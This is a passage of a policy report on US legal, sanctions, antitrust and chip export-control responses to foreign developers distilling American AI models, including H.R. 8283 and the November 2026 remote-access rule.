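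Anthropic's logs would give it some advantage over xAI, but Anthropic would still have to prove that Claude's answers shaped the rival's model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts this difficulty in AI cases generally. The defendant could say that it used Claude only to check its own model's work, which also requires many structured requests. A contract claim might avoid part of this problem if the terms forbid harvesting the answers at all.

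One earlier lawsuit claimed that jailbreaking a model to extract information was trade secret theft. According to Sokhansanj, observers found the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before the court ruled on it.

Prosecutors have so far found it easier to bring cases over hardware. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing American AI technology to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Export control law clearly covers such servers, so the prosecutors did not need a new legal theory. The Commerce Department's investigation of Chinese companies such as Moonshot, reported by Schwartz in The Information in July, also concerns access to chips.

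### Can rivals legally warn each other?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But they are unsure how much they may share, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits.

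Narrow sharing about fraudulent accounts and their methods would probably pass that test, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, but cautious company lawyers will limit it until they have clearer guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing about cybersecurity, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. Neither clearly covers distillation, because a distiller that pays for its answers may not threaten the security of the computer system. FDD (2026) also notes that the 2014 statement does not cover information that could reveal business details or affect prices, and warnings about distillers may include a lot of customer data.

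AI companies face a greater legal risk if they act together. If three of them agreed to cut off the same cut-price reseller, it could accuse them of conspiring to remove a discounter. In 1966, the Supreme Court condemned a similar arrangement, in which General Motors and its dealers worked together to stop sales through discount outlets. The companies would be safer if they shared only the evidence and each decided separately whom to ban. ProMarket similarly warns that AI security coalitions must not become a front for a cartel.

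In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced a bill to protect companies that work together in good faith on certain AI security risks. Schnabel and Crane support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). The protection is an affirmative defence, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), so a company could still be sued and would have to prove in court that it qualified.

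AI companies have made this harder by also asking for a much broader exemption that would let them agree to slow down AI development. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts asked about coordinated slowdowns for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. Sharing a list of suspicious accounts restricts competition far less than a joint slowdown, so the case for guidance on distillation should be easier to make.

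Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than this debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department tells them whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. They could seek a letter about distillation without waiting for an act of Congress or for the general cooperation guidelines that the Justice Department and FTC are still rewriting. But the letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a reseller that lost its accounts could still sue.

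## What can the US government do to those who distil?

The US government can punish a foreign company without first proving a case in court. It can restrict exports to the company, freeze its American assets or forbid Americans to do business with it. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have taken any of these steps against a company for distillation. The table lists the main instruments, some of which are only proposed.

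| Instrument | Who uses it | Trigger | Effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4 | Federal agencies | Industrial-scale distillation by foreigners | Warnings, shared defences, a search for penalties | In force since 23 April |
| H.R. 8283 | State, Commerce, the President | A foreign "model extraction attack", or supplying accounts for one | Public list, vote on export limits, optional sanctions | Passed by a House committee, not law |
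| Entity List | A committee of agencies led by Commerce | Reasonable cause to believe a company acts against US security or foreign policy | Licence needed for controlled goods, software and technology | Available, unused for distillation |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | The President | Significant theft of trade secrets that threatens the United States | At least five of twelve sanctions | Available, unused for distillation |
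| Emergency-powers sanctions | The President | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Frozen assets, ban on dealings with Americans | Threatened in July |
| Federal defence standard | NIST | None | Guidance for AI companies | Proposed in an October bill |
| Export licence for a model | Commerce | A risk to national security | Company needs permission to supply the model | Used in June for another reason |

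### The White House memo

Kratsios's April memo, NSTM-4, gives agencies instructions but no new legal powers. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four commitments in the memo. The government will tell American AI companies what it knows about distillers, help the companies coordinate, work with them on best practices for stopping large campaigns, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

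The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and recommended defences, but penalties have been slower to follow. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the subject. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still called for such listings.

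### A bill to name and sanction distillers

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Two Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced it on 15 April. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Supporters such as FDD Action (2026) say the bill would close a loophole in the chip controls.

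As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The requests must also get around the owner's access controls, come from false or unauthorised accounts, or break terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials may infer the sender's purpose from the pattern of requests, the use of coordinated accounts or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on the same kinds of evidence in February.

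The definition covers foreigners anywhere but leaves out Americans. A British university that trained a small model on 1,000 answers obtained through its own account would count as an attacker if the owner of the queried model forbade this in its terms. Elon Musk's American company xAI would not, although he admitted that it had partly distilled OpenAI's models. A Chinese developer that bought saved conversations from a reseller might also fall outside the definition, which refers to "querying", because the developer would have sent no queries.

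Critics object that terms of service are private contracts, which vary between companies and can change at any time. They want the bill to require deliberate account fraud as well as systematic extraction, and to explicitly protect safety research and open-source development, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). Requiring fraud would spare the British university. It would weaken the bill very little, because nearly all the campaigns that worry the US government involve false accounts.

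Once the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out attacks and which had supplied the attackers with accounts. It would publish the names of those that had attacked "in the past year", which may be too short a period. If the President signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and the department took the full 180 days, it would finish on 29 June 2027. On a strict reading, the list would then not cover the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic says ended on 5 June 2026, or anything in the American agencies' entry for DeepSeek, which stops in mid-2025.

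The provision on the Entity List has a larger gap. The agencies would have to vote within 210 days on whether to list attackers, but only for attacks after the State Department finished its assessment. If the assessment took 180 days, the vote would cover only attacks in the remaining 30. The President could still impose sanctions for earlier attacks, because that part of the bill has no such limit. These dates come from the introduced text, and the committee's amendments may have changed them.

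The amended bill seems to do more for AI companies than the original, which gave them a confidential way to report attacks to the Commerce Department. Under the amended version, Commerce would also have to share information about threats with them, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). CBO expects the extra work to require the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031. It also expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties.

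H.R. 8283 will lapse if it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Just Security thought Congress might add it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which nearly always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). If H.R. 8283 lapses, its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. A new version would have a reasonable chance, since every Democrat who voted in committee supported the current one.

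### Export limits and sanctions under existing law

Commerce can put a distiller on the Entity List under existing law. According to IAPS, the agencies need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is acting against US security or foreign policy. Once the company is listed, anyone who wants to send it American chips, software or technology must apply for a licence, which BIS normally refuses. IAPS adds that a listing serves as a warning to cloud companies and suppliers that business with the company is risky.

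But listing a developer might not stop it from getting answers from American models. BIS has long treated the use of software on a provider's own servers as a service rather than an export of the software, so an American company could arguably still sell a listed developer access to its model. BIS listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to the American agencies, Z.ai was nonetheless distilling American models by mid-2026. The listing also didn't prevent it from releasing GLM-5.2.

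The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 is harsher. It requires the President to identify foreign people and companies that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens the country's security or economic stability. The President must then impose at least five of twelve sanctions on each company and freeze the assets of any individuals he names. The government first used the Act on 24 February 2026, though not against a distiller. IAPS points out that the Act also covers anyone who gave significant support to the theft, which could include resellers. The word "benefited" might cover a developer that bought saved conversations. Using the Act against any of them depends on the disputed claim that a model's behaviour is a trade secret.

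Once the President has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets him freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it, whether or not the company has broken any law. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones, according to Fedasiuk.

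Sanctions of this kind would stop payments and end hosting and licensing deals between American companies and the developer. Just Security supports using them, but wants the government to give American businesses time to wind down existing contracts and to exempt some transactions. H.R. 8283 would authorise the same sanctions specifically for distillation. Passing the bill would show Congress's approval, but the President could impose the sanctions without it.

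### A federal defence standard

The government could also help AI companies defend themselves against distillation. IAPS proposes that NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, set minimum standards for controlling access and for detecting and responding to distillation campaigns. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain least, because they already have specialist teams and share what they find. Smaller model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators would gain more, and distillers already buy access through some of them.

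A bipartisan bill from October 2026 would have NIST write guidance against distillation and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. The guidance could help even without legal force, because large customers and insurers often ask whether a supplier follows what NIST recommends. But distillers could read it as well, so NIST would have to describe the methods in general terms and leave companies to choose their own thresholds in private.

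### Deciding who may use a model

So far the government has mostly let AI companies choose their own customers. A law could instead require every American company that sells access to a frontier model to verify who its customers are, as banks must. Providers that check their customers would then no longer lose business to those that don't. The law could also make American cloud platforms and aggregators find out who ultimately uses the model, which a provider acting alone can't do. A partial precedent is the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal for identity checks on foreigners who rent computing from American cloud companies, though it did not cover the sale of a model's answers.

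Lawmakers would find it hard to decide how large a customer must be before the rule applies. Suppose they tried to spare ordinary users by requiring checks only on accounts that spend more than $500 a month. The accounts in Alibaba's alleged spring campaign averaged 26 exchanges a day. If each exchange had 15,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, an account would have cost about $82 a month at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. Every account in the campaign could have stayed below the threshold. A limit low enough to catch them would also apply to many programmers, and resellers could still pay people to open accounts in their own names.

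The other approach is to treat access to a model as an export. The Commerce Department came close to doing so in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter" covering Fable and Mythos. Such a letter tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product, and it takes effect without a public rule. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Commerce acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

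Mills describes the letter as the first use of export controls directly on model weights. But Anthropic withdrew the models even from API customers, who never receive the weights. Either the letter treated access as an export too, or Anthropic did not want to risk a violation. The stated reason was not distillation, but the case showed that Commerce can halt the sale of a model very quickly. While the halt lasted, it prevented anyone from distilling Fable by buying answers from Anthropic, but it also prevented people from using Fable for honest work.

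A narrower rule could require a licence only when the customer is a Chinese company or someone acting for one. Anthropic already refuses such customers, so its policy would hardly change. Resellers would face much more risk, because supplying a Chinese developer through false accounts would become an export violation. American prosecutors regularly bring export violation cases, whereas no court has accepted the argument that distillation is trade secret theft.

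Such a rule would probably lead American companies to turn away foreign businesses whose ownership was unclear, because they could face penalties for supplying a Chinese customer by mistake. The rule also could not stop a Chinese developer from learning from an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss-20b, since US export rules generally exempt software that anyone may download.

### What would a sanctioned developer lose?

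Detection alone has not deterred the Chinese developers. IAPS argues that they presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service and went ahead because the expected consequences were trivial compared with the value of the answers. Sanctions could change that calculation, but how much would depend on the developer.

According to Fedasiuk, sanctions could cut a developer off from American cloud services, American investors and Western business customers. Alibaba has a lot to lose because its foreign business is large. A developer that sells mostly in China has less to lose, particularly if it already can't buy the best American chips. Moonshot's greatest loss might be the computing it rents abroad. It usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all of this computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown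 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Suppose distillation saves a developer four months on each model, and sanctions would set it back six. The threat of sanctions deters the developer only if it thinks the chance of being sanctioned is above two thirds. After a year of accusations without sanctions, few developers would put it that high. The threat also gets weaker if Washington restricts the computing that sanctions would take away for other reasons. The BIS rule of November limits overseas computing for Chinese companies whether or not they distil, and sanctions cannot take away computing that a developer has already lost.

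Just Security argues that letting the President choose whether to impose sanctions would give him something to bargain with, which automatic sanctions would not. He could offer to hold off if a developer closed its false accounts and made commitments that Washington could verify. The reasoning is sound, but a promise to stop distilling would be very hard to verify, because a developer could close its own accounts and keep buying transcripts from a reseller. Just Security also concedes that past US responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property give sceptics good reason to doubt that Washington will act.

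### Can Washington reach the resellers?

The Commerce Department already adds companies to the Entity List for diverting restricted goods through third countries. Fedasiuk suggests treating distillation middlemen the same way. But a reseller of Claude accounts does not import servers, so an export ban alone would do it little harm. Freezing its assets and blocking its payments would hurt it more, since it has to pay American companies for access. Even then, a small reseller could reopen under another name.

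H.R. 8283 would cover foreign suppliers that "knowingly and intentionally" help companies get around a provider's location limits. It would exempt services that only disguise a user's location so that people in countries such as China can reach the open internet. An aggregator that never asks who its customers are could say it did not know it was helping them get around the limits. Resellers based in the United States fall outside the definition, though American courts can reach them more easily.

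Many resellers will be in countries where Washington needs the local government's help. Just Security reports that on 24 April the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Fedasiuk doesn't expect sanctions to stop a determined developer, which could work through aggregators or data-labelling firms abroad. He does expect sanctions to push developers towards slower, smaller and more expensive channels. That would make large campaigns harder to run, because they need a reliable supply of accounts.

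### Who checks the evidence?

Fedasiuk supports sanctions but thinks punishing a foreign company based on its accuser's internal analysis raises due process questions. He wants CAISI or another independent body to learn to verify a distillation attack itself and to publish criteria for what counts as one. That body would also have to distinguish a distiller from a company that had merely trained on text from the open internet.

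CAISI could compare a provider's account records with the requests and test a developer's published weights for watermarks. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AP that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests will be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". A finding by CAISI would be more credible than one by Anthropic, but Beijing would hardly accept it as neutral, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which decides on export restrictions and promotes American business.

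An outside check could still catch mistakes such as the impossible dates in the September advisory. Such mistakes are embarrassing in a security notice but would be far more serious in a decision to freeze a company's assets.

H.R. 8283 would only partly solve this problem. Its assessment would produce findings about each developer, and Just Security hopes these would show how much each depended on distillation. But the State Department could not publish an AI company's confidential information without the company's permission, so the public might see a developer's name and little else. The critics 何 describes want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for every name. This modest change would also help Washington persuade other governments.

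### Negotiating with Beijing

Trump has had diplomatic reasons to hold back. In April, Chan told AP that the President might not want to "rock the boat" before his visit to Beijing in May. The State Department did send Beijing a formal message that month. China's embassy in Washington replied that China takes intellectual property seriously and opposes the "unjustified suppression" of its companies. The two governments held talks in Chengdu in July, but the dispute worsened that month when Kratsios accused Moonshot and Bessent threatened sanctions.

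China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 9 September, about two weeks before Xi Jinping visited Washington, but did not say what they would be. The threat is serious because in earlier disputes Beijing has restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. During the visit the two sides agreed to hold talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House said they would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The ministry had offered to discuss distillation in such talks.

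Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said they both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what he meant by minimal, he said they had not gone into definitions, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported (*Trump*, 2026). Neither he nor Bessent mentioned an agreement on distillation in these accounts. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

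The Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so concern for relations with Beijing can't fully explain the lack of sanctions. Those restrictions apply to Chinese companies in general, and Washington did not have to prove wrongdoing by any of them. To sanction Moonshot or Alibaba, it would have to defend disputed evidence against a particular company and risk retaliation against uninvolved American businesses. The US-China trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Ng expects Trump and Xi to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

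## Do chip export controls limit distillation, or does distillation defeat them?

The Commerce Department's November rule limits the computing power that Chinese developers can rent abroad, but not the answers they can buy from American models. Whether it slows distillation depends on how far those answers can substitute for computing power.

In a 2026 report on how China obtains American AI technology, the House Select Committee on the CCP describes API access as the same loophole as renting chips in other countries. The teacher model's owner pays for the computing that trains the model and produces each answer, so a Chinese developer that buys answers benefits from American hardware without importing any. On this view, distillation defeats the chip controls, at least in part. Anthropic agrees that distillation undermines the controls, but argues that large-scale distillation "requires access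 to advanced chips". If so, the controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training.

Anthropic's claim is true of training on the answers, which requires advanced chips, but not of collecting them. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in Alibaba's alleged spring campaign produced 1,000 tokens of new text, the collection would take up about 115 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

### How much computing does a distiller borrow?

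Generating the answers takes a modest amount of computing by the standards of AI training. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, the 28.8 million exchanges would cost about $3 million, assuming 15,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per exchange. If the provider spent all of that on chips at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed in calculating V3's training cost, it could buy 1.5 million chip-hours, or about 1,400 chips running day and night for the 45 days of the campaign. The real number is probably much lower, because the price also covers research, staff and profit.

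The distiller gains more from the computing that went into training the teacher, which all of the teacher's customers share. But while a developer that rents 1,400 chips can train whatever it likes on them, one that buys answers gets only text and still needs its own chips to train a model.

### Where a developer's chips go

DeepSeek has published enough figures to show how much computing that takes. Its December 2024 technical report on V3 gives the chip time for the final training run, and a September 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature* gives the additional time taken to turn V3 into a reasoning model. In early 2025 the company also disclosed how many chips it used to serve both models to the public. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. The models are old, but few developers have published such a complete breakdown for a newer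 one.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Could a teacher's answers replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training V3, including training on longer texts | 2,783,000 | No |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for V3 | 5,000 | Partly |
| Training R1-Zero, a trial model that supplied early examples for R1 | 101,000 | Largely |
| Generating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | Yes |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | Very little |
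| Serving V3 and R1 for one day | 43,500 | No |

With unlimited answers from a better reasoning model, DeepSeek could perhaps have skipped R1-Zero and bought its fine-tuning data. That would have saved 106,000 chip-hours, less than 4 per cent of the 2.9 million used to train V3 and R1.

Pre-training accounts for about 95 per cent of that total, and replacing it with text bought from a teacher model would be far more expensive than doing it. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At $30 per million tokens, that much output from a frontier model would cost $444 million, about eighty times what DeepSeek said the whole final run cost. A developer can avoid pre-training more cheaply by starting from another company's open-weight model, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into Qwen. But that company still needed chips to train the model, and the student is limited by what the company chose to publish.

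Fine-tuning, the stage where distilled answers are most useful, needs so little computing that no plausible export control could stop it. At the speed of V3's pre-training, one pass through the 28.8 billion tokens that Alibaba may have collected would take about 5,200 chip-hours, or 0.2 per cent of V3's training. Even for a model that needed ten times as much computing, a developer with a thousand chips would finish in just over two days.

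Reinforcement learning is different because the student model has to make its own attempts, and this kind of training has been taking a rising share of the computing. Everything after pre-training took 0.2 per cent of the chip time for DeepSeek's V3, and the work on R1 added about 5 per cent. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had used more than 10 per cent as much computing to post-train V3.2 as to pre-train it. As this share grows, a distiller needs more chips to get the full benefit of the answers it has collected.

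These figures exclude experiments. Before a final run, developers train many smaller models to find out which data and methods work. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the computing OpenAI paid for in 2024 went to this kind of research. A teacher model's outputs can save a developer some of these experiments by providing examples of good answers, but they don't reveal how to mix the data or keep a very large training run stable.

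Serving users also takes a lot of chips. DeepSeek used about 1,800 H800s to serve users on an average day in early 2025, which over nine weeks adds up to as many chip-hours as it took to train V3. Distilling a large model into a smaller one reduces the number of chips needed, but a developer can use its own large model as the teacher instead of a competitor's. It can also publish the weights and leave much of the serving to others, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

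### Do answers make chips more or less valuable?

Distillation mainly improves the quality of the model that a given number of chips can produce, though it looks unimportant when measured by the chip time it saves. Epoch AI guessed that distillation makes a follower's computing several times as effective.

The effect of distillation on chip controls depends on whether it multiplies the value of each chip or adds a fixed benefit. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of its American rival's computing power, and distillation makes each chip worth three. The developer then trains as if it had 30 per cent of the rival's computing power. If tighter controls take away half its chips, it falls to 15 per cent, the same proportional loss as it would suffer without distillation. If distillation instead adds a fixed amount, worth 20 per cent of the rival's computing power however many chips the developer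 has, the developer again starts at 30 per cent, but losing half its chips only takes it down to 25 per cent.

The experiments on small models partly support both views. In the OpenThoughts-Agent study, reinforcement learning helped a model far more once it had trained on a teacher's work. That supports Anthropic's position, because the teacher's examples made the later computing much more productive. But fine-tuning on those examples had already produced a larger gain with far less computing. So chip controls can hardly prevent that first gain, which takes little computing, but they limit how much a distiller can improve the model afterward.

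R1 is a poor test of the argument, although people often cite it. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US government blocked its sale to China, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, so DeepSeek could have bought its H800s lawfully. If it did, R1 shows that the first version of the controls was too loose, not that distillation can defeat tight controls.

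Tighter controls also give developers more reason to distil. A company that can't get enough chips will pay more, and take more risks, for anything that helps it do more with the chips it has. The US government should therefore expect more attempts at distillation as it restricts access to computing power, even if each attempt produces less.

### The November rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. Several companies built businesses on renting out chips this way. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*, Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia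 chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. The House Select Committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in the region and that ByteDance was having about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips installed in Malaysia.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It controls the chips inside a data centre rather than declaring rental an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. The rule also applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. It covers companies based on their ultimate parent, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary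 in Singapore. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later starts to supply such customers above the limit. BIS will decide applications case by case.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they may "face future export restrictions". Existing rentals could therefore continue in early December.

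The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. This mainly helps online shops and social media companies. But the chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model, so a data centre with ByteDance as a customer would have to know what ByteDance is running.

Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with Chinese entities. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

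BIS tightened its limits on computing power, but the same rule removed the control on model weights, which had never been enforced and was the only export rule written specifically for models.

### What 12 million TPP buys

TPP measures a chip's peak speed. BIS calculates it by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do per second by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. That is more than three times 4,800, the threshold at which BIS has controlled a single chip since 2023 (Rhodium Group, *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls*, 2023). A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, does about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 36,000.

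$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s} \qquad\qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 333 \text{ B200s}$$

Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and fewer than five racks would reach the limit. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s in Malaysia total about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the limit.

The rule mainly restricts pre-training and barely restricts fine-tuning on distilled answers. DeepSeek's H800s have the same TPP as the H100, so its figures allow a rough estimate of what a Chinese developer could do while staying just below the limit. With about 757 such chips, the developer could repeat V3's final training run in five months and the further work on R1 in eight days. It could fine-tune a model of that size on all 28.8 billion tokens from the Alibaba campaign in seven hours. But a training run ten times as large as V3's would take more than four years.

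According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to each data centre, or to several "linked" ones that share work and data as a single system. A developer could try renting 750 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. This would suit separate experiments or services for users in different countries, but would help little with one very large training run, in which the chips must exchange data constantly.

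The rule also does not seem to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, because those chips are never exported. The House Select Committee had recommended separate restrictions on American cloud providers for this reason. Although the rule refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, BIS describes it as a way to stop Chinese companies from training and running advanced models on American chips. BIS does not mention the sale of a model's answers in its summary.

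Much will depend on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licences, and it may not enforce the rule enthusiastically. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, took this to mean that the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end". Data centres may be cautious anyway. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had told its customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits.

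### Chips that China buys, smuggles and makes

Chinese companies can buy chips as well as rent computing power. The January policy that allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China also covers AMD's MI325X, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. The conditions include limits on volume, checks on customers and independent testing in the United States. Beijing must also approve the purchases, and has done so for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The House Select Committee cited reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach Chinese companies.

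Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, before it stopped shipping them, which would be 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so these sales would still have given Chinese companies about a hundred times the computing power that a data centre abroad may now rent to them without a licence. Allowing the sales is hard to reconcile with restricting the rentals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and so help it develop better frontier models.

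Smugglers supply additional chips, but nobody knows how many, because the shipments that get through aren't counted. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips through a front company. They allegedly sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia and were paid by companies in Hong Kong and China.

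Chinese companies have also obtained advanced chips by deceiving manufacturers. According to the House Select Committee, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million computing components for a Chinese design company called Sophgo, which passed them on to Huawei, a company TSMC was not allowed to supply. The Institute for Progress puts the figure at more than two million. Either way, a good part of Huawei's supply of nominally Chinese AI chips has come from Taiwan.

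When the committee wrote its report, Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 910C, was roughly comparable to the H100, and American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Measured by TPP, ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would equal about 82,000 H100s, so this one offshore project could supply about two fifths as much computing power as Huawei's maximum output for the year. This is the best argument for the November rule, because it suggests that China could not quickly replace the computing power its companies rent abroad.

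Chinese production has probably grown since then, but it still faces several shortages. China has been unable to buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip, since the Dutch government agreed to block their export in 2019. The committee says China still can't make chips at scale with the 5-nanometre process and has virtually no domestic supply of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Most Chinese developers also depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so changing chips means rewriting code. This can be done, as Meituan apparently showed with LongCat, but it takes engineers away from other work.

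### The bills before Congress

The November rule is only a regulation, and a later administration could withdraw it. Several bills would write chip controls into law.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | In the Senate's defence bill since July, expected in the final version |
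| Chip Security Act | Make exporters confirm where their advanced chips are | Expected in the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Extend controls on chipmaking equipment to the whole of China and press allies to do the same | Expected in the final defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear authority to control remote access as it controls exports | Passed by the House in January, not by the Senate |

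In July, Senator Jim Banks had the AI OVERWATCH Act added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The last obstacle was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who agreed on 3 December to let the three chip bills into the final text (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The defence bill nearly always passes, so the chip bills had a good chance of becoming law. If they fail, Democrats will probably take up the subject when they gain control of Congress in January. They pressed Trump on it during Xi's September visit (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

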